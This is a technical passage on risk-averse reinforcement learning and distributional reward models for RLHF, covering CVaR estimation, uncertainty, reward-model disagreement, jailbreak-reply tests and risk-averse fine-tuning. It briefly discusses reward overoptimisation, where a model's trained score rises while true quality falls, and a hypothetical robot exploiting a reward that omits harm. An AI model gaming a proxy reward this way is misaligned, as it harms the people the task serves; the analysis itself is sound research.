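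Other results also suggest that caution need not reduce reward. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), the SDAC agent exceeded its cost limit on a car-and-button task at α = 1. At the more cautious setting of α = 0.25, it had the fewest violations and the highest reward of all the methods compared. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) report the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks, with competitive returns. Their agent combines a CVaR limit on costs with noisy training of the reward critics, so the returns may be due as much to better exploration as to caution.

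These gains apply to the trained policy. Neither WCSAC nor ORAC guarantees safety during training, when the agent still has to find out what is dangerous.

### How much data a tail needs

The smaller α is, the less data there is to estimate CVaR from. With 200 sampled returns, the estimate at α = 0.01 is the average of the lowest two.

Take the earlier action that pays 10 with probability 0.998 and −2,000 otherwise. Its true CVaR at α = 0.01 is −392. An agent that plays it 200 times will get one of three estimates:

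| Losses in 200 plays | Probability | Estimated CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67% | 10 |
| one | 27% | −995 |
| two or more | 6% | −2,000 |

None of these estimates is close to −392, and the most likely one shows no danger. After 50,000 plays, the agent would have seen about 100 losses, and its estimate would typically be within about 40 of the true value.

A critic can do somewhat better than this, because it learns from single steps and combines them. An agent can predict a double loss before it suffers one, but only if it has seen Risky lose at least once.

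The learned tails also contain errors. In the spy game, Yang and colleagues found that as α decreased, the IQN agent's costs fell further below the limit and varied more between training runs. The errors in this game made the agent too cautious, which reduced its reward. The Huber loss also adds bias, and the researchers left measuring that bias for later work.

Safety tests have the same problem as training. For the first WCSAC, the costs reported for the worst tenth of test episodes come from only 30 episodes out of 300. That is enough to show a drop from 142 to 14, but it provides very little evidence about accidents that happen once in 10,000 episodes.

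### Narrow predictions in unfamiliar states

More samples help only if the agent visits the dangerous states. For a state it has never visited, the network extrapolates the return distribution from other states, and nothing forces that distribution to be wide.

Risk aversion can lead an agent to choose an action it has never tried. Suppose an agent has learned Risky's return distribution well but has never tried a third action. Its network predicts a return of 4 for the third action at every quantile, because that action resembles some safe ones. A risk-neutral agent takes Risky, which has a mean of 7. An agent that chooses by CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the untried action, because that action's predicted CVaR is 4 and Risky's is −20.

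The opposite error also occurs. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that errors in the quantile estimates can add to their spread when data are scarce. A risk-averse agent then mistakes its lack of data for randomness in the returns, and may avoid a harmless action.

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a risk-averse objective such as CVaR also protects the average return against some changes in the environment's probabilities. CVaR at level α is the lowest mean return possible when each outcome's probability can rise to at most 1/α times its old value. At α = 0.5, the probability of the loss in Risky can at most double, from 0.1 to 0.2. The mean is then 10 − 30 × 0.2 = 4, which is the CVaR. So an agent that chooses by this CVaR has allowed for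 the loss becoming twice as common. It hasn't allowed for a loss missing from its distribution, because doubling a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Clements and colleagues estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately by training two networks, A and B, on the same targets. The training method gives them different random influences, so they tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. If *y*<sub>i</sub> is a network's output for quantile *i*, the estimates are

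$$\text{parametric}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_i^A-y_i^B)^2\big],\qquad \text{intrinsic}=\mathrm{Cov}_i\big(y_i^A,\,y_i^B\big)$$

For example, suppose that for an untried action one network outputs 1, 7, 3 and 9 for four quantiles, and the other outputs 6, 8, 2 and 4. The variance of the first network's outputs is 10, and that of the second's is 5. Together they give an estimated parametric variance of 6.5 and an intrinsic variance of only 1, because the two sets of outputs vary together very little across the quantiles. If both networks had learned Risky perfectly, with ten quantiles each, their outputs would match at every quantile, so the parametric estimate would be 0 and the intrinsic estimate 81.

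The researchers tested this on a small grid beside a cliff. The route along the edge has an expected return of 4.8, but a gust of wind can knock the agent off. The safe route always returns 4. Two cautious agents learned the safe route. The agent that used the ordinary variance of the quantiles overestimated the role of chance, so it took longer to identify the safe route and fell more often during training than the agent that used the covariance.

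Their agent avoids actions with high intrinsic uncertainty but explores those with high parametric uncertainty. Exploring them makes sense in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real cliff. *DRL-ORA* (2023) instead adjusts the agent's risk level during learning to guard against parametric uncertainty, much as Automatic Risk Adaptation does using a measure of novelty.

Disagreement between networks is also an imperfect warning. After five winning plays of Risky, both networks may predict a return of 10 with certainty. When the agent learns from its own predictions, the disagreement measures uncertainty about the next target, not about the whole return.

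Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues for caution both about which environment the agent is in and about chance within a single run. Robust methods usually list the environments that might be real and prepare for the worst one. Rigter objects that this can sacrifice performance in almost all of them for a very unlikely one, and that it ignores bad luck within a run.

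*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses two risk measures. The inner one covers chance within each possible environment, and the outer one covers uncertainty about which environment is real. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of Risky's loss is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. If it averages them to 0.1, the CVaR at α = 0.8 is 6.25 and it takes Risky. If it keeps them separate, the CVaR is 9.25 in the environment with the lower probability and 3.25 in the other. An outer CVaR at α = 0.5 counts only the worse environment, so the agent takes Safe.

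As data arrive, the agent updates its beliefs and the outer layer matters less. Han and colleagues proved convergence for tasks with finitely many states and actions, and tested the method on two simple problems and on hedging options. The agent must still begin with beliefs that allow for the danger.

### Caution with a fixed dataset

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience, can't reduce its ignorance by exploring. Its critic must also predict the returns of actions that the new policy would take next, which the data may not include. If the critic overestimates those returns, the Bellman update spreads the error to its estimates for earlier states.

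Armengol Urpí and colleagues deal with this by keeping the policy close to the data. Their algorithm, O-RAAC, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions and then adds a learned correction:

$$\pi(s)=b+\lambda\,\xi(s,b)$$

Here *b* is an action from the imitation model, ξ is a correction trained to raise the CVaR, and λ limits the size of the correction. If the recorded drivers steered by 5 to 10 degrees and the correction can't exceed 2 degrees in either direction, the policy will steer by 3 to 12 degrees. The imitation model keeps the agent's actions close to those in the critic's data, and the correction makes the agent averse to bad outcomes that happen by chance.

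They report better risk-averse performance than risk-neutral methods on several robot control tasks, and good average performance when conditions changed. A test of the method without its imitation part shows the price. A simulated car risked large penalties if it drove fast:

| Agent | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Steps at risky speed | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC (O-RAAC without imitation) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
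| WCPG (bell-curve critic) | 79.8 | 15.8 | 13 | 24 |
| D4PG (risk-neutral) | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |

The cautious car's average return was 40% lower, but its CVaR was three times as high. WCPG, the method from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, was also meant to produce a cautious agent, but that agent drove just like the risk-neutral one.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) describes a second approach, CODAC, which adds a distributional critic to conservative Q-learning. That method lowers the predicted returns instead of restricting the actions, so the agent is less likely to act on an optimistic guess about an action it has no data on. Rigter proposes a third approach, in which the agent learns a model of the environment from the data and applies one risk measure to both the randomness in the environment and the uncertainty about the model. *Risk-sensitive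 Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* cautions that such models take a lot of computation and that their errors can build up over many steps.

Offline learning is attractive in dangerous settings because careful people or well-tested controllers can supply the data. But careful drivers have few accidents, so their records contain little evidence about the rare, very bad outcomes that a cautious agent needs to learn about.

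### Harms that the reward leaves out

More data wouldn't help if the reward omitted the harm. Suppose a delivery robot can take the road, which returns 12 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2 because of traffic. It can also cut across a flowerbed, which always returns 8 because the reward doesn't include a penalty for damaging the flowers. A risk-neutral robot takes the road because its mean return is 10. A robot that chooses by CVaR at α = 0.2 values the road at 2 and the flowerbed at 8, so it tramples the flowers on every trip.

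CVaR and the other distortions depend only on the distribution of the measured return. If two actions have the same return distribution, the agent ranks them equally even if one injures someone. Subtracting a penalty for the harm may not prevent it either. With a penalty of 5 for the flowers, the cautious robot would still prefer a certain return of 3 to a possible return of 2, because caution gives extra weight to bad luck, not to certain damage.

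A separate cost signal has the same limitation. In the navigation tasks of Yang and colleagues, every unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, however serious it would be in reality, and anything not listed as unsafe has a cost of 0. The safety critic can learn the distribution of these costs perfectly and still predict the same cost for a light touch and a hard collision.

McCarthy and colleagues' building-management task illustrates the gap. The reward favours low demand on the electricity grid, the cost measures departures from a comfortable temperature, and power cuts happen at random. At α = 0.05, both cautious agents, WCSAC and ORAC, kept the CVaR of the temperature cost within its limit, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit even on average. But neither the reward nor the cost directly measured the share of the building's energy demand that went unmet during power cuts. That share was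 0.66 for WCSAC and 0.63 for ORAC, slightly worse than SAC-Lagrangian's 0.61.

Rigter counts doubt about the reward function as parametric uncertainty, so an agent could instead be cautious about the reward itself. A robot that thought the flowers might matter could avoid them until it knew more. But ordinary training would make it more and more certain that they don't matter, because each trip across the flowerbed would return 8. To learn that the flowers do matter, it would need information from outside the reward, such as a person's objection. A reward model trained on human judgements can also make mistakes.

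## What does a distributional reward model learn about human judgement?

Chatbot developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they train a reward model on human judgements and then tune the chatbot to score well on it. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, while a distributional one gives several possible scores, each with a probability, and so can show that people disagree about the response.

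A distributional reward model scores a finished text, and the spread in its scores comes from differences between raters, one of whom might give the text 9 and another 2. The spread in a return distribution comes instead from what might happen after an action. The spread in scores is also different from the variation among the responses a chatbot might write to the same prompt.

### From choices to scores

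Raters usually see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of picking response *a* over response *b* depends on their scores *u*:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means that raters split evenly, a gap of 1.1 that 75% pick *a*, and a gap of 2.2 that 90% do. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

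When 75% of judgements favour *a* over *b*, every rater may slightly prefer *a* and sometimes choose *b* by mistake, or a quarter of the raters may strongly prefer *b*. The model learns the same gap between *a* and *b* in both cases.

### What one score hides

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. For example, raters may have different values, follow different instructions, have information that the model isn't given, or make mistakes.

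Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant takes 1 unit of benefit from each of these users but gives 50 units to each of the 20% with low incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2. Yet 80% of raters pick the response that leaves the grant out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

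Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average share of wins against all the responses, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win. Their proof that this can differ from the average score uses three responses:

| Response | Raters' scores | Average score | Borda count |
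|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 from 60% of raters, 0 from 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 from 90%, 1 from 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 from everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average, and 60% of raters prefer it to B. The reward model still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. Without C in the data, A would come first. A rater who wants B to win could also help it by claiming to prefer C to A. Voting theorists have long known that Borda counts can be manipulated this way.

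The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, but they can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution, in one of two forms. The mean-and-variance model predicts a bell curve for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that *a* beats *b* is then

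$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Suppose *a* has a mean 2 points higher than *b*. If both standard deviations are 1, *a* wins 92% of the time. If *a* divides raters and has a standard deviation of 3, it wins only 74% of the time. Against a response 2 points better than itself, the divisive *a* wins 26% of the time instead of 8%. A model can therefore infer spread from a response that loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones unusually often.

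The categorical model uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and learns a probability for each, much as C51 does for returns. It then computes the chance that a score drawn from *a*'s distribution exceeds one drawn from *b*'s, counting ties as half. Unlike C51, which trains on observed rewards, this model trains only on choices.

The spread represents differences between judgements, not doubt about the model's estimates, so more data would not remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked this on artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's true score equals its number. From 0.8 up, the score is either double the number or zero, with equal probability. Both distributional models correctly predicted a large spread above 0.8. A standard model followed the Borda count, which ranks responses 0.9 and 0.4 equally even though their average scores are 0.9 and 0.4.

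They also summarise how much hidden context a whole dataset contains:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much the predicted means differ between responses, and the extra term in the denominator is the average spread within a response. If the numerator is 3 and the extra term is 1, *r*² is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variation.

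The real test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When a model trains on both sets of labels together, the standard behind each label is hidden from it:

| Training labels | *r*², mean-and-variance | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
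| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the conflict without any information about which standard a rater had used. The absolute values are less informative because they differ between the two models. The categorical model's training includes a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which may partly explain its lower values.

### A test on harmful replies

Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

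| Reward model | Training labels | Ranks responses by | Harmful reply scores higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
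| Categorical | both | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the distribution did not help by itself. The categorical model ranked the harmful reply higher in 60 pairs when the researchers used the mean of its distribution, compared with 47 for the standard model. The number fell to 25 only when they ranked replies by a very low quantile. That change did not reduce the categorical model's helpfulness accuracy, which was already 2 points below the standard model's.

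Caution works here because raters tend to disagree more about harmful replies. Suppose a harmful reply's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe reply's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their 0.01 quantiles are about −2.7 and −1.3, so the safe reply ranks higher at that quantile. But the method doesn't treat harm as worse than unhelpfulness. It favours whichever reply scores higher at the low quantile, and a refusal can score badly there too, because raters who judge helpfulness reject it while others approve.

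The researchers also made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. In the original data, the prompt often indicated which standard applied, so a reward model could switch between them. The experiment tested only the reward models. Tuning a chatbot to score well on the 0.01 quantile might lead it to produce responses that the reward model wrongly rates as uncontroversial.

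### Can comparisons reveal a distribution at all?

Comparisons between responses generally can't reveal how raters' scores are distributed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not show which of two responses has the higher average score. Suppose every rater gives response A a 0, while half give B a 3 and the other half give it −1, so B averages 1. If B's scores were 1 and −3 instead, it would average −1, but exactly half the raters would still pick B. B's worst score also differs between the two cases, so the comparisons don't determine the lower tail, which a cautious designer needs to know.

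Comparisons with more responses add information, but the distributional models interpret it by assuming that the scores of two responses are independent draws. Usually, the same rater judges both. If some harsh raters take 3 points off every response, their choices stay the same, so no amount of comparison data can be used to detect the low scores.

The categorical model is also ambiguous because its loss depends only on the order of the ten scores. Moving the lowest score from 0 to −100 would alter the means, the CVaRs and *r*² but none of the predicted choices. Each response's 0.01 quantile would stay on the same step of the scale, so ranking responses by that quantile would give the same order. For this model, a quantile is therefore a sounder basis for caution than an average over the tail. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which their method recovers the true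 distribution.

### Learning from ratings instead

Numerical ratings avoid part of this problem because they record how good a rater thought a response was. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, uses them to build a quantile reward model, QRM, in two stages:

1. An existing reward model with 8 billion parameters turns each prompt and response into a list of features and stays frozen. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, 19 linear regressions predict the quantiles of the rating at levels from 0.05 to 0.95, using the quantile loss described earlier.
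2. A small gating network reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. It trains on pairwise choices, with the mean of the combined distribution as the score.

The combined quantile at level τ is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at the same level:

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

The formula averages quantiles, which is not the same as mixing probabilities, although Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution. Suppose everyone rates a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and each attribute has a weight of one half. Mixing the probabilities would give 0 or 1 with equal chance, whereas the formula gives 0.5 at every quantile level, with no spread. Because QRM keeps only the spread within each attribute, it can miss the conflict between helpfulness and harm that mattered in the jailbreak test.

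That spread reflects the model's errors as well as disagreement between people, because a linear regression on fixed features can't predict every rating. Dorka did not train on conflicting labels from several raters for the same response, and leaves that to future work.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, QRM scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied QRM's features scored 83.6. So most of the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model came from parts of the design that QRM shares with ArmoRM. The benchmark uses only the mean of the distribution QRM predicts. On the safety section, QRM scored slightly lower than ArmoRM (91.1 against 92.2).

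Dorka then tuned two copies of a language model with QRM. One received the mean as its reward, and the other received a cautious utility that ranks responses as the exponential criterion does. After training, the cautious copy had higher quantiles at levels from 0.05 to 0.25 and a similar mean. But QRM supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the result shows only that tuning can raise QRM's own estimate of the lower tail without lowering its estimate of the mean much. An outside judge would be needed to show that people would find fewer of the responses very bad.

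### Disagreement between people and errors in the model

If half of all raters give a response 9 and half give it 1, ten well-trained reward models might all predict 5, even though the raters disagree. Conversely, the models' predictions may range from 3 to 10 for an unusual response that everyone would rate 7, if their training data contained nothing like it. For a single response, the models' errors are parametric uncertainty and the raters' disagreement is intrinsic uncertainty.

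To study the errors in reward models, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten models on the same data with the same settings. The scores for a single response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Some of this variation is harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another. The gap between the scores of a good and a bad response varied less between models, with an average variance of 2.37 for ordinary chat and 0.09 for reasoning problems.

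They define risk as the probability that tuning leaves the language model worse than it was at the start. Their method, RAPO, replaces the reward *R* for a response with

$$S=\frac{R-c}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the variance across the reward models and *c* is the average reward for the prompt, with more weight on the reliable scores. Suppose three responses have rewards of 6, 5 and 3, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. Then *c* is about 4.1, and the new scores are about 0.2, 0.9 and −1.1. The second response now gets the most encouragement. Subtracting a tenth of the variance, a common alternative, gives 5.1, 4.9 and 2.9 and leaves the first response ahead.

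Dividing by the variance makes the tuning respond less to unreliable scores, whether high or low. This differs from caution in the usual sense, because it also weakens the penalty for an uncertain low score. Banerjee and colleagues prove that weighting changes by the errors' covariance gives the lowest risk if the errors follow a bell curve and the language model changes only a little. RAPO approximates this rule in a form that works with PPO.

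They tested it with a separate reward model, fitted to human preferences, in the role of the true reward. The table shows how often tuning made the language model worse, for the smallest and largest changes allowed:

| Language model | Change allowed | Ordinary PPO | Subtracting variance | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
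| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The improvement on the larger model is striking, and unlike the result of QRM's tuning run, it was judged by a model that wasn't used in training. But that judge is still a reward model, and the measure doesn't show how much the successful runs improved.

### Choosing among finished responses

A developer can also apply caution without further training. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several responses, then chooses one by applying the exponential criterion to ratings from different people. The parameter β sets how cautious the choice is.

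Suppose four raters give one response 9, 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7, 7 and 7. The first response is worth about 7.1 at β = 0.1 and ranks above the second, but at β = 1 it is worth about 4.4 and falls below it. A variant called DARC-ε picks the response with the least disagreement among those whose value is within ε of the best.

In the human evaluation, the researchers kept the raters who supplied scores for choosing responses separate from those who judged the results. They compared the method with picking the response that had the highest estimated mean:

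| Prompts | Method | Average rating | Disagreement | Average for the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Most disputed fifth | highest mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most disputed fifth | DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

Disagreement here is the standard deviation between raters. In the least disputed fifth of prompts, 80 of 100 comparisons between DARC-ε and the baseline were ties. In the most disputed fifth, DARC-ε won 51 and lost 4. Disagreement also fell on those prompts, but some of the fall was to be expected because the researchers selected them for high disagreement about the baseline's responses.

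Caution raised the average rating as well as reducing disagreement. As on Atari, the higher average means that the baseline fell short, here because it estimated the mean poorly. Zou and colleagues suggest that caution helps because the average rating of a divisive response is harder to estimate. With four raters, a standard deviation of 2 between them gives an error of about 1 in the average, compared with about 0.25 for a standard deviation of 0.5. The response with the highest estimate is therefore often a divisive one whose estimate is too high by chance.

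Most developers don't have several human ratings for each candidate response. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each response slightly and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they controlled for average reward and length. But a score that changes when only the wording does, and not the meaning, is a sign of error in the reward model. The measure therefore mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so a developer can't tell whether a response with a high value is controversial or just hard for the model to score.

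### When pessimism costs too much

Errors in a reward model grow more serious as tuning continues. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the score a language model trains on can keep rising after the model's true quality has begun to fall, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) recount in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One response is to consider every set of scores close to the learned ones and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable set.

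Wang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic and that developers should limit the worst regret instead. Regret is the difference between a policy's value and the value of the best policy under the same scores. If every available response is poor, a policy that picks one of them has a low value but little regret.

Take three responses with learned scores of 10, 9 and 0, and suppose the errors in these scores could total as much as 20. Under the worst-value rule, the best policy picks each response a third of the time. The worst error always falls on the response the policy picks most often, so spreading the choices evenly limits the loss, even though one of the responses scores 0. Under the regret rule, the best policy picks them about 52%, 47% and 2% of the time, dividing nearly all its choices between the two high-scoring responses.

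In training, the regret rule becomes a small bonus for responses that score well but that the language model rarely writes. The assumed error grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The highest true quality reached during training, as measured by a held-out "gold" reward, was:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a common variant of PPO | 1.27 |
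| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

In this benchmark, guarding against the worst value gave worse results than using no robust objective. This is evidence against one form of pessimism about the reward model, but not against caution when users disagree, because Wang and colleagues judge a policy by the average preference of all users. The spread between users doesn't affect which policy is best by that measure.

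### Whose objections count?

A designer who cares about the spread of ratings must decide how much weight to give the unhappiest raters. Suppose 98% of raters score a frank answer 8 and 2% score it 1, while everyone scores an evasive answer 4.

| Rule | Frank answer | Evasive answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.9 | 4 | frank |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 6.6 | 4 | frank |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 4.9 | 4 | frank |
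| Exponential, β = 2 | 3.0 | 4 | evasive |
| 0.01 quantile | 1 | 4 | evasive |

The 0.01 quantile, which worked best in the jailbreak test, lets 2% of raters block a response here. Using it can favour the most easily offended raters, and a rater who learned this could exaggerate an objection to block a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But in their college example the minority has the most at stake, and a rule that ignores strong preferences serves that minority badly.

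The distribution can't show which minority deserves protection. Some low scores come from people a response would harm and others from people it merely annoys, but a comparison records each as one vote against it. The distribution also covers only the raters the developer recruited. If none of them are low-income students, the response that omits the grant has no low scores, and even the most cautious rule will select it.

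## What happens when language models are trained against their worst outputs?

A chatbot can answer the same prompt in many ways because it picks each word partly at random, and some prompts tend to produce worse answers than others. If a reward model scores each response, the scores therefore form a distribution, and a developer can train the chatbot to raise the lowest scores. In tests on small models, this has reduced toxic and harmful text. The tests provide much less evidence about harms that occur once in thousands of responses.

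Suppose a developer samples ten responses from each of two models, five to an ordinary prompt and five to a hostile one:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hostile prompt | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 | 9, 9, 8, 2, 0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Steady | 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7, 7, 6, 6, 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

Uneven has the higher mean. CVaR at 0.2 averages the two lowest scores out of ten, and by that measure Steady is far better.

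This calculation pools the two prompts, so both of Uneven's worst scores come from the hostile one. The developer could instead take the worst fifth of the responses to each prompt and average the results, which gives 4 for Uneven and 6 for Steady. The ranking is the same, but training on the pooled score would target only the hardest prompts, while training on the per-prompt score would also target the weakest responses to easy prompts.

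### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) pool the model's responses to different prompts in a batch. A fixed reward model scores each response, and PPO trains the model only on the lowest-scoring share. The reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. So that the model also learns from successes, they start with one already fine-tuned on positive text and shrink the share gradually, as CeSoR does.

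They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. It had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, or complete passages from two collections of partly toxic text (Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts) without being toxic. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better:

| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
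| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gains over ordinary RLHF are several times the standard deviation across training runs. The film result is less certain, because the two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over only three runs. The table averages the responses to the worst prompts, so it doesn't show whether bad responses to ordinary prompts became rarer.

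The risk-averse version had higher perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written text. On film reviews, its perplexity was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes training more risk-averse, raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. In a single run on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the risk-averse version also scored better on the worst prompts and had slightly higher perplexity.

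Perplexity on existing text doesn't measure whether the text a model generates makes sense. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". A sentiment classifier rewards that continuation, even though it makes the review incoherent.

Chaudhary and colleagues also report that the risk-averse model did better than the ordinary one across all prompts, not only the worst ones. This may be because it moved further from the starting model, which would fit its higher perplexity.

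### Limiting drift one token at a time

For Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, the risk is drift, meaning that training may pull a model too far from the reference model it started as and damage its other abilities. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Their version, Ra-DPO, minimises

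$$-\ln\sigma(u-\delta),\qquad u=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},\qquad \delta=\beta D(y_l)-\beta D(y_w)$$

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response, *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one, and π and π<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities of a response under the trained and reference models. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, *u* is about 0.14. Setting δ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

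At every point in a response, the drift *D* compares the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and applies a risk measure such as CVaR, then adds up the results. This makes the risk nested, or dynamic. Because δ is a difference, equal drift along both responses cancels, so the formula doesn't limit total drift.

Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between following preferences and limiting drift on film reviews, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. But a model with low drift can still be harmful. If the reference model gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses, a model that copies it perfectly has no drift and gives dangerous advice just as often.

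### Searching for failures that sampling misses

A model can learn directly from a bad response only if the response turns up in training. If its probability is 1 in 100,000, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 20,000 samples. Ordinary training therefore slows down as it makes bad responses too rare to correct.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find such responses. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample each response *y* in proportion to

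$$p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where *p* is its probability under the main model and *r* is its reward. This favours responses that score badly but that the main model might still write. Suppose the main model gives a bad response with a reward of −5 one time in a thousand, and otherwise a good one with a reward of 5. At β = 1, the bad response would make up 96% of the new samples.

Each update raises the expected reward on the main model's own samples, as usual, and lowers the probability of the bad responses that the second model has found. The second model keeps learning too, because the main model's weaknesses change.

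In a toy test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the exact probability of a swear word or similar term could be calculated. Under standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. With RePULSe, it kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same.

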